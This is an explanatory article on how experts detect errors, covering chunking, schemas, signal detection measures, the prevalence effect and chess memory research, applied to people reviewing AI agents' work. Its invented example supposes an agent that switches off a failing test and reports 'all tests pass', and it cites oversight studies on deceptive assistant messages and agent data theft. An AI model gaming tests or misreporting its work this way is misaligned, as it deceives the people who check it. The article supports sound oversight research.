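# How experts detect errors: schemas, chunking and pattern recognition, and what carries over to reviewing the work of AI agents

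## What experts bring to finding errors

Experts often notice sooner than newcomers that something is wrong with a piece of work or a situation in their field. Psychologists have studied this advantage in chess players, radiologists, programmers, editors and fire commanders, among others. They explain it mostly by what experts hold in memory, though they disagree about the form this knowledge takes. How experts detect errors is now a practical question too, because somebody has to check the results of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

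In an invented example, an online shop's code calculates discounts in nine separate places, and a software engineer asks an agent to replace them with one shared function. An hour later the agent returns changes to 34 files, a one-page summary that ends "all tests pass", and a log of 260 actions. The engineer has the afternoon to decide whether anything is wrong. One file may still round prices the old way. Or the agent may have switched off a failing test at action 190, in which case the last line of the summary would be true but wouldn't show that the code works. The engineer doesn't know how many errors there are, if any, or where to look for them.

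### Memory, chunks and schemas

A review like this relies heavily on working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Someone who reads a door code and repeats it on the way to the door is using working memory, and a question from a colleague can make them forget the code. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* says that information lasts about 15 to 20 seconds in this store unless the person keeps rehearsing it. Its capacity is also small, and every estimate is far below 34 files. The psychologist George Miller put it at seven units in 1956, give or take two. Nelson Cowan later lowered the figure to four, give or take one, and *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* gives about three for people who cannot silently repeat the material to themselves. Capacity also depends on the kind of material, and *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* notes that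 people can hold more digits than words.

Long-term memory keeps information more permanently, and *Delayed memory for complex visual stimuli does not benefit from distraction* describes its capacity as potentially unlimited. It holds, for example, the address of a childhood home and the knowledge of how to add up a column of figures. Most accounts of expertise attribute the expert's advantage to what long-term memory can supply to working memory, which stays small.

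The units in Miller's and Cowan's estimates are chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person stores in memory and recognises as one unit. Someone who reads 911007101123 one digit at a time has twelve items to remember, but someone who recognises the emergency number 911 and the fictional spy 007 can remember it as four chunks, 911 007 101 123. *What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) explains this saving with the idea of a pointer, a reference that working memory holds to a chunk in long-term memory, however many elements the chunk contains.

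Gobet and colleagues also distinguish deliberate from automatic chunking. A person who recodes the binary string 0000011110010011 as 1939, and then remembers 1939 as the start of the Second World War, is chunking deliberately. Automatic chunking happens unintentionally as someone becomes familiar with a field, and they think most expertise develops this way. Because experts cannot simply list chunks they never set out to form, researchers have to infer them from evidence such as pauses in speech and eye movements. The word "chunk" also has different meanings in competing computer models of the mind. In ACT-R, it is a piece of factual knowledge such as 2 + 2 = 4, while in Soar it is a rule that links a condition to an action.

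A schema is organised knowledge in long-term memory of how a kind of situation or object usually goes. Most adults have one for restaurants: customers sit down, order, eat, pay and leave. The schema covers restaurant visits in general and leaves details such as the dish and the price open, whereas a chunk is usually one particular group of elements. Chess researchers have proposed a structure with features of both, called a template, which is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, include in their definition of a schema that the situations it covers call for a similar response. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* gives the example of a pupil who knows a certain type of word problem. The pupil sees from a few cues which formula applies, looks for the numbers it needs, and ignores the rest of the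 text. The whole schema takes up one place in working memory, which leaves room for the details of the problem.

Pattern recognition means matching what a person perceives to something already in memory. It lets people recognize a friend across the street by their walk, before they can name a single feature.

### From match to mismatch

Together, these pieces give the basic account of how an expert finds an error. The engineer opens the code change and recognises it as the type that moves a calculation from many places into one. The engineer therefore expects a call to the shared function to replace each of the nine old calculations. The tests should stay as they were, since customers should pay the same prices as before, and the log should show a full test run after the last edit. The engineer may never put these expectations into words. In the twenty-first file, the engineer stops at a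 line that multiplies a price by 0.9. The line is ordinary code, and it stands out only because the engineer does not expect it in a change of this type.

Klein (2008) gives patterns much the same role in the recognition-primed decision model, in which recognising a situation brings to mind both what to expect and a workable action. In this model, patterns also highlight the most important cues, so they direct attention before anything has gone wrong.

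A mismatch can be a missing step. Suppose the agent made its last edit at action 240 and never ran the tests again. Every entry in the log is correct, so the engineer can notice the missing test run only if they expected one.

A mismatch therefore depends on what the reader expects. A newcomer may read the line with the 0.9, understand every symbol and find nothing odd, because they didn't expect anything different. Expectations can also mislead. An unusual but correct solution will look suspicious, and a fault that fits the expected pattern will go unnoticed, much as a reader who knows what a sentence should say can fill in a missing word without realizing it. Experts also know so many innocent reasons for an oddity that they can explain away a real error, a risk novices mostly avoid.

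### Detection, diagnosis and action

Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis is saying what is wrong and why. Responding to the error is separate from both. People can succeed at any one of these while failing at the others.

Lopez, Sharp and colleagues (2021), in *Bumps in the Code*, studied professional software developers through video recordings, observation and interviews, and described their troubles using a sequence from research on human error: detection, identification and recovery. Identification is similar to diagnosis and includes knowing what the person should have done instead. Recovery means removing the effects of the error. The developers often went through this sequence several times, and their stories show that its stages are only loosely connected.

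Two programmers working as a pair, whom the researchers call Marcus and Joe, dealt with one recurring problem by restarting a program, a rule of thumb that did not require them to know the cause. A developer called Dereck accidentally brought a service down while copying it to a live server. He could tell that something was wrong, but at first suspected that other people had broken it at their end. Another developer, Valentin, put up with a recurring error for over a year, using temporary fixes to gain time to find a good solution. Two people looking at the same text can also differ in whether they detect an error. A piece of website markup looked fine to Joe, and its syntax was correct, but Marcus saw that it did not reflect how the site organised its information.

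A reviewer can usually take different actions from a developer. The engineer in the invented case can approve the agent's change, ask a question, send the work back or refuse it. An engineer who writes "why is this 0.9 here?" has detected the error without diagnosing it, and that may be enough to prevent harm. The engineer might also diagnose the fault exactly, judge it harmless and approve the change. So a study that counts reviewers' comments measures a different ability from one that counts their correct explanations, and neither count means much without the number of sound items that reviewers wrongly flagged.

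### Who counts as an expert

Research on the expert advantage depends on studying the right people. In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, Ericsson reserves the term "expert performance" for superior results that a person can reproduce on tasks representative of the field. Chess masters meet this standard because they almost always beat recreational players in tournaments. But Ericsson warns that people regarded as experts by their peers sometimes do no better than novices, even at tasks central to their work, such as picking stocks.

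Years in a job are also a poor substitute. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, traces the popular ten-year rule to studies of famous musicians and chess players, and finds several faults in it. Ten years was an average, and people differ in how much and what kind of practice they need. Time at work rarely equals time on the task. Some people become journeymen, who work competently without supervision, and stay at that level. Hoffman describes an expert as someone whose judgments are "uncommonly accurate and reliable" and who can deal with certain rare or tough cases.

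Hoffman is more relaxed than Ericsson about the evidence, though, because in many occupations nobody has performance data and researchers cannot feasibly collect them. The advice is to combine at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of method:

- interviews about a person's career and training
- professional standing, such as licences
- measured performance on familiar tasks
- analysis of whom colleagues turn to for help
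- techniques for drawing out what the person knows

Studies of error detection can usually meet the stricter standard, because researchers can plant errors in a text or program and count how many each reviewer finds.

Many studies still sort people by rank. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* criticizes researchers' tendency to label medical students as novices and senior radiologists as experts, because wide knowledge does not necessarily bring perceptual skill, and skill in one branch of radiology may not carry over to another. Similarly, an engineer's fifteen years of writing code should not be counted as fifteen years of reviewing it, and nobody has yet reviewed agents' code for that long.

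### Rival explanations

People with proven skill may notice more because they have stored a very large number of small patterns. This is the chunking theory, which William Chase and Herbert Simon developed from their work on chess. As Chassy and Gobet (2011) summarise it in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, practice and study build up many perceptual chunks, some of which are linked to useful information, such as which moves are likely to be good in a given type of position. Similarly, a code reviewer might recognise a familiar three-line pattern and think to check what happens when the list is empty. If this theory is right, the advantage should be narrow, and should shrink when the material no longer contains the familiar patterns, even if the subject is the same.

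Other researchers doubted that chunks alone could explain how experts keep hold of complicated material, because working memory holds only a few chunks and an interruption ought to clear them out. *Functional cerebral reorganization* describes two theories from the mid-1990s that addressed this problem, one by Ericsson and Walter Kintsch and one by Fernand Gobet and Simon. Both propose larger knowledge structures that let an expert store new information in long-term memory quickly and retrieve it when needed. A reviewer with such a structure could notice that a statement on page 40 contradicts one on page 3. However, Gobet and colleagues complain that researchers have built very few computer models of schemas, and that theories stated only in words are too open to interpretation. With such theories, it is easy to credit a schema afterwards with whatever an expert happened to notice.

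Research on medical images starts from perception instead. *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* describes a holistic model in which experts form an overall impression of a radiograph faster than novices do, and this impression then guides closer inspection of suspicious areas. The gist of an image is what a viewer takes in during the first fraction of a second. Theorists disagree about whether the overall impression comes before the detailed inspection or forms alongside it. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* also raises the possibility that the impression relies on mechanisms similar to chunking, which would make the two explanations less opposed than they look. Unlike chunking, the holistic model requires a whole that the viewer can see at once.

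Experts may look in better places. The information-reduction hypothesis holds that they learn to ignore redundant or irrelevant material, such as healthy lung tissue in a chest scan, and spend their time on the rest. This is compatible with the holistic model, and a radiologist could well do both. In a different version, experts search more widely and weigh more possibilities than novices do. *The Racer's Mind* recounts that chunking theory was meant to replace this idea. A colleague can teach a reading order or a checklist in an afternoon, but not thousands of stored patterns. So if strategy accounts for most of the experts' advantage, novices who follow an expert's route through the material should catch up quickly.

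The oldest explanation is innate ability. Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that the same innate factors produce outstanding achievement in very different fields, and Ericsson notes that a version of this view is still widely accepted. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* gives more weight to experience, especially good practice and ample, accurate feedback. Reviewers may never get such feedback on the errors they let through. If ability were the main cause, experts should keep their advantage in unfamiliar fields, and a quick newcomer should need only brief instruction to overtake a veteran of ordinary talent.

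## Measuring how well a reviewer detects errors

Testing any of these explanations requires a fair measure of how well someone detects errors. The catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, is not enough on its own because anyone can raise it to 100% by objecting to everything. Suppose researchers give Ana and Ben the same 100 code changes, 20 of which contain a planted, or "seeded", error. Ana flags 18 of the faulty changes and 40 of the 80 sound ones. Ben flags 14 faulty changes and 4 sound ones. Ana has the higher catch rate, 90% against 70%, but a colleague who works through her list has to check 58 flags to find 18 errors, while Ben's list has 14 errors in 18 flags.

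A reviewer's catch rate depends both on how well the reviewer tells errors from sound items and on how readily the reviewer flags anything. Signal detection theory, whose classic text David Green and John Swets published in 1966, separates the two.

### Four outcomes and two curves

Each decision about an item has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
|---|---|---|
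| Item contains an error | Hit | Miss |
| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, also called the catch rate, is the share of errors that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Ana's false-alarm rate is 50% and Ben's is 5%.

The theory assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion. Errors usually arouse more than sound items do, but a subtle error may arouse very little, and an odd but correct line of code may arouse a lot. On a graph of how often each degree of suspicion occurs, the sound items form one bell curve and the errors form another further to the right, overlapping the first. The reviewer sets a cut-off and flags everything above it. A lower cut-off catches more errors but also flags more sound items. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off can catch every error without flagging some sound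 items.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means a reluctance to flag. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but if they are bell-shaped and equally wide, both numbers follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

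c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Ana's d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and her c is −0.64. Ben's d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, which comes to about 2.17 using unrounded values, and his c is 0.56. Ben is much better at telling errors from sound changes, and Ana catches more errors only because she flags changes more readily. If Ben adopted Ana's criterion, he would catch about 96% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of about 33%, both better than Ana's rates.

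Overall accuracy can hide such differences too. If half the items in a set are faulty, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 30% of the sound items judges 80% of the set correctly. So does one who catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.81, but the second reviewer misses three times as many errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this reasoning to people who oversee AI, using the example of two forensic analysts whose decision support systems lead them to different strategies.

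The formulas don't work for perfect scores, which are common on small tests, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends a standard correction that adds half a hit and half a miss. A reviewer who catches four errors out of four then gets a hit rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

The sign of c depends on what a researcher treats as the signal. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the signal is correct advice from an AI, so a positive c means the person tends to reject the advice. When the signal is an error, a positive c means the person tends to accept what they review.

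### ROC curves and AUC

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes a reviewer at only one criterion. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from very strict, where both rates are near zero, to very lenient, where both are near 100%. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and higher sensitivity bends the curve towards the top left corner.

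Researchers can draw this curve without asking people to change their criterion. They ask people to rate how sound each item seems, say from 1 to 5. Counting only the 1s as flags gives one point on the curve, counting the 1s and 2s gives another, and so on.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the suspicion levels for faulty and sound items follow equally wide bell curves, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. The AUC can be computed from ratings without assuming bell curves, but it doesn't measure how suspicious a reviewer must be before rejecting an item. A reviewer with an AUC of 0.92 might still approve every faulty change, despite usually rating faulty changes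 as more suspicious than sound ones.

### Experts checking an AI judge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used seeded errors to measure how well people check an AI's judgments. EduPanel is a system in which three AI agents score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. They recruited 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and some teaching experience. The participants were experts by background, but nobody had first measured how well they judged videos.

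The experts watched 12 videos on subjects such as meiosis and Kepler's third law, and scored each on ten qualities without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. The researchers warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been replaced with false ones, each at least two points away from the original. After discarding the unclear cases, the researchers had 26 seeded errors and 80 AI scores that they judged correct.

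If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the seeded errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, which means the experts could tell wrong scores from right ones moderately well but were reluctant to object. The AUC from the full range of ratings was 0.77, close to the 0.79 that a d′ of 1.13 predicts. These figures are pooled, so they describe the group and not any individual expert.

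Experts caught more of the false scores when the error was larger, from 29% at two points off to 41% at three and 55% at four. They also caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Doubting a score rarely led the experts to revise their own. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a seeded error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without acting on it. But these percentages include ratings where the expert had no doubts. The experts had also scored every video themselves beforehand, so keeping their score was often the right response to a bad one from the AI. Still, someone looking only at revisions would have had almost no way to tell which AI scores the experts distrusted.

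### How rare errors change the best criterion

About a quarter of the AI scores in that comparison were wrong. The share of reviewed items that contain an error is called prevalence, and it may be far lower in real review. Suppose an agent's log has 400 steps, of which 4 (1%) are wrong. A good reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag, on average, 3.2 of the 4 errors and 39.6 of the 396 sound steps, so only about 7% of the flags would be right. This reviewer's d′ is 2.12, nearly twice that of the EduPanel experts, but most of the flags would still be wrong because sound steps outnumber errors 99 to 1.

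A stricter criterion would reduce the false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general formula for the best one. If correct decisions earn nothing extra, it simplifies to:

β = (share of sound items ÷ share of errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here β is how many times likelier a given degree of suspicion must be for an error than for a sound item before a reviewer should flag the item. If the two curves are equally wide, the matching criterion is ln(β)/d′. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, β is 99 and the best criterion is 2.16, which is very strict. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel, so β is 1 and the best criterion is zero, which is neutral. The table gives averages over many such logs.

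| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught (of 4) | Sound steps flagged (of 396) | Total mistakes | Total cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (the reviewer's own) | 80% | 10% | 3.2 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 119 |
| 2.16 (best for equal costs) | 13.5% | 0.06% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 343 |
| 0 (best if a miss costs 99) | 86% | 14% | 3.4 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 114 |

The reviewer who weights misses and false alarms equally makes the fewest mistakes but catches only 13.5% of the errors. This barely improves on approving the whole log unread, which would produce 4 mistakes. A low catch rate can therefore come from a sensible policy as well as from poor skill. Greater sensitivity would help much more. With a d′ of 4 and the best criterion for equal weighting, a reviewer would catch about 80% of the errors and wrongly flag fewer than one sound step per log.

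By the same formula, the EduPanel experts were not especially reluctant to flag errors. Their criterion was 0.72, below the optimum of about 1.0 for their sensitivity when a quarter of the scores are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm.

### The prevalence effect

When targets are rare, people become stricter about reporting one, often without intending to. The resulting rise in misses is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of an airport-security game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

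*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches when targets were present in about half of trials with their searches when targets were present in at most 30%, and usually 2–5%. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

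A leading explanation involves two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, which corresponds to c. The other is how long the person searches before deciding that nothing is there. An engineer who stops reading at the twentieth of 34 files will miss every error in the rest, however suspicious those errors would have looked. The formula for c counts these misses as if the engineer had seen the errors and let them pass. Some laboratory misses have a simpler cause, which is that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon.

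Radiologists are subject to the effect in their own specialty. Breast cancer is rare among the women they screen, at three or four cases per 1,000 in North America according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital practice over nine months, slowly enough to keep prevalence at about 1%. The practice's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

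False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these rates give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which is the expected shift. But they give a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, so the shift in criterion may not explain all of the extra misses. The clinic figures come from a single reading of each case, and the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation was, if anything, higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed they were treating real patients.

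Expertise doesn't seem to protect against the shift. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professional searchers and novices in how far their criterion shifted. An expert may start with better sensitivity and still miss many errors after a long run of clean work.

The shift was larger when people got feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. In some categorisation tasks without feedback, people became more willing to flag as targets grew scarcer, and began to count milder cases as targets. Reviewers of an agent's work seldom get an immediate verdict on each decision, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect for them. But the radiologists in the hospital study weren't told about the inserted cancers they had overlooked, and they still missed far more than in the laboratory.

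### Seeding errors to keep reviewers alert

If people miss rare targets because they don't expect them, adding more targets might help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. People detected more rare targets only when they were given short bursts of search with frequent targets and feedback, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

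Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a cleaner result by spreading out the extra targets. Students looked for a letter T among 11 distorted Ls, and a T was present in 10% of 250 trials. In the experimental condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always had a T, and showed students its location after each answer. With these extra trials, students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials, while false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. In a follow-up with two targets, T and O, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials.

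Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. A software team could similarly seed errors into agents' code changes. If the result with letters carries over, seeding only switched-off tests would make reviewers better at finding switched-off tests and little else. It is also unclear whether the method works for harder material. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what two independent readers achieve.

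### Advice from an AI

Advice can also change what reviewers flag. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions covered eight sets of tasks, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive.

Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. A third group worked through subtasks from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had often already filled in the answers. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people as the group's answer.

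Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% for people working alone, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks), because help raised accuracy on questions the models got right and lowered it on questions they got wrong. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates, and on those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. On questions that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points respectively. In one conversation, an AI assistant gave an answer that presumed the user was male, then said that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included that reading, but two of the three people who saw them chose "not deceptive".

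Shi and colleagues had Sonnet and Gemini answer the same questions separately, and used those answers to sort the questions. The answers were not exactly the advice that people saw, and on two sets of tasks the models could search the web when answering separately but not when assisting. The 20.6% is therefore not a hit rate, and d′ cannot be calculated from these figures. The researchers also could not show that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so it is unclear how much of the difference the assistance caused.

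The robot tasks are closer to error detection because people have to catch unsafe plans. People working alone correctly refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That rate fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. People with help were therefore less likely to refuse either kind of plan, which is consistent with a stricter criterion for refusing. Without the false-alarm rates, we can't tell whether their sensitivity also changed.

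### Documents without separate items

All these measures require a count of items, which a test set of 100 code changes has but a 40-page report doesn't. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors in such a report and also objects to ten sound sentences, each on a different page. If the researcher counts by page, the false-alarm rate is about 25% and d′ is 0.67. If the report has 1,000 sentences and the researcher counts by sentence, the same review has a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a d′ of 2.33.

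Counting whole documents avoids this problem but ignores where the error is. In the hospital study, radiologists marked the location of anything suspicious, but a cancer counted as missed only if the radiologist reported the case as negative. A radiologist who recalled a patient because of the wrong spot could therefore get credit for a hit.

Radiology researchers developed free-response methods to handle both difficulties. The reviewer marks every place that seems suspicious and rates each mark. A mark close enough to a real error counts as locating it, and any other mark is false. The free-response version of the ROC curve plots the share of errors located against the average number of false marks per image or document, so it needs no count of sound items. An engineer who leaves eight comments on a change with three errors, two of them in the right place, has located 67% of the errors with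 six false marks. To get a single score, researchers can calculate how often a real error gets a higher rating than the most suspicious false mark in an error-free document. An error the reviewer didn't mark counts as having the lowest rating.

For text and code, researchers would have to decide how close a reviewer's mark must be to the error, for example on the same line, in the same function or in the same file. A contradiction between page 3 and page 40 has two locations, and a reviewer who marks only one may or may not have understood the contradiction.

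Errors in an agent's work are also often connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists cascades, in which one error influences several later events, among the ways long runs go wrong. If an agent misreads a currency at step 30 and uses the wrong amount in the next 50 steps, a reviewer who flags step 30 could be credited with finding one error or 51, depending on the scoring. Treating the 51 as separate observations would also make the estimate of d′ look far more precise than it is.

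A low d′ may reflect the material under review more than the reviewer's skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can notice them. If a log omits the command that switched off a test, even an excellent reviewer can't detect that command by reading the log.

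Finally, the correct answer may be in dispute. In the EduPanel study, the experts' blind scores agreed only moderately, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A single researcher settled the reference scores after consulting the AI's comments. Reassuringly, the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when Dong and colleagues set the reference scores by four other rules that used only the experts' blind scores. But a consensus can also be wrong. All 12 experts accepted a video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and the AI correctly objected.

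Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in their own labels. They had picked out one agent log as a case where people relied too much on a model's verdict of "suspicious", but when they reread the log, they found the data theft the model had described. Seeding errors does not fully solve this, because researchers know only which errors they added. If a reviewer finds an error that was already there, it counts as a false alarm unless somebody checks.

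## Chess masters' memory for positions: chunks and templates

Chess avoids some of these difficulties. Ratings rank players by their results, so researchers don't have to guess who the experts are, and computer programs now judge moves better than any human. But most of the classic experiments tested players' memory for positions, and remembering a position is a different task from finding a mistake in it.

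### De Groot's five-second test

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud while they chose a move. He found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But masters found good moves early, while weaker players spent much of their time analyzing bad ones. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, repeats de Groot's claim that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

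De Groot also tested how much players can take in during those first seconds by showing them an unfamiliar position for five seconds or less and asking them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level scored much lower. Most of the masters' advantage disappears when the pieces stand on random squares, so they do not simply have better memories.

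### Chase and Simon's experiment

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test and looked for a way to identify the chunks. They reasoned that if a master remembers 20 or more pieces and working memory holds about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five pieces.

They tested only three people: a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur two ranks below master) and a beginner. The positions came from published games between advanced players. Half were middle games, about 21 moves in, with 24 to 26 pieces left, and half were endgames, about 41 moves in, with 12 to 15 pieces left.

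In the recall task, the researchers showed the player a position for five seconds, then hid it behind a partition. The player set up as much of it as possible on an empty board. If any piece was wrong or missing, the researchers cleared the board and showed the position for another five seconds, repeating this until the player got every piece right.

| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
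| Middle-game pieces correct after one look | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame pieces correct after one look | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Chunks recalled per middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Pieces in the first chunk, middle games | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The master needed three or four looks to reproduce a middle-game position perfectly, and the beginner once needed 14. Almost all of the master's advantage came from the first look. On each later look, the master added about four pieces and the other players added five or six, though the others had more left to add.

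The master's 16 pieces were well below the number de Groot's masters had recalled. The master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, none of them in mid-exchange. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the Class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games within a second, but remembered those positions only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

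In the other task, the player built a copy of a position beside the original and could glance at the original as often as needed. Chase and Simon filmed this and assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Players seldom left more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, but the gap averaged about three seconds when they looked back before placing the next piece. In the recall task, where there are no glances to count, Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between two chunks.

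They then checked whether the pieces in a chunk were related in any of five ways: one attacks the other, one defends the other, they stand on adjacent squares, they have the same colour, or they are of the same type. Only 3% of the pairs that players recalled within two seconds of each other had none of these relations. Among pairs recalled with a longer pause between them, 26% had none, close to the 32% expected by chance. The quick pairs in the recall task also had nearly the same mix of relations as pairs from a single glance in the copying task (a correlation of 0.89), so the two methods gave similar chunks.

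More than three quarters of the master's 77 chunks contained a chain of pawns, a castled king (one behind its pawns near a corner), or a cluster of pieces of one colour, all very familiar patterns.

Chase and Simon had expected the three players to recall the same number of chunks and the master's chunks to be larger, but the master also recalled more chunks. They suggested that the master either grouped chunks into bigger structures or filled in part of the board by informed guessing.

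### How a pattern brings up a move

Chunking theory describes recognition as a sorting process. When a player looks at part of the board, a discrimination network in memory sorts the pieces there through a series of tests. In the chess program that Gobet and Simon later wrote, each test checks what the next piece is and where it stands. The result determines which branch to follow, and the last branch ends at a stored chunk. Working memory then holds a pointer to that chunk, and the player can use any information linked to it in long-term memory, such as a promising move or a danger. The player then looks at another part of the board, and the process repeats.

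For example, when a castled king stands behind three unmoved pawns, the pawns block its escape, so an enemy rook that reaches the back row unopposed gives checkmate. A beginner has to work this out, but an experienced player recognises the pattern and immediately checks who controls the back row. Chase and Simon thought it "no mistake of language" for masters to say that they see the right move.

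The recall experiment gives evidence that masters store larger groups of pieces, but it did not test whether recognising a group brings a move to mind.

The number of chunks a master needs is uncertain. *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) cites an early estimate by Simon and Kevin Gilmartin of 50,000 to 100,000. Simon and Gilmartin had written a program that recalled positions using far fewer patterns, and they extrapolated to the number it would need to match a master. Chase and Simon thought a "modest vocabulary" of patterns would account for the recall of the master they studied. More recently, Gobet used 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster.

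The larger figures are the number of chunks a particular program needs, and nobody has counted the chunks in a person's memory. The total also depends on what counts as a different chunk. Gobet and Simon's program stores pieces together with their squares, so the same group of pawns one column to the left counts as another chunk.

### Why the theory needed templates

Later experiments didn't fit a theory based only on small chunks. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. As the number of boards grew, players recalled a smaller share of the pieces, but still more than the theory could explain. With practice, one master could recall nine boards with better than 70% accuracy, putting back as many as 160 pieces. Seven chunks of five pieces would account for only 35. Other researchers had found that a distracting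 task between seeing a position and recalling it hardly hurt masters' recall, although it should have pushed the chunks out of working memory.

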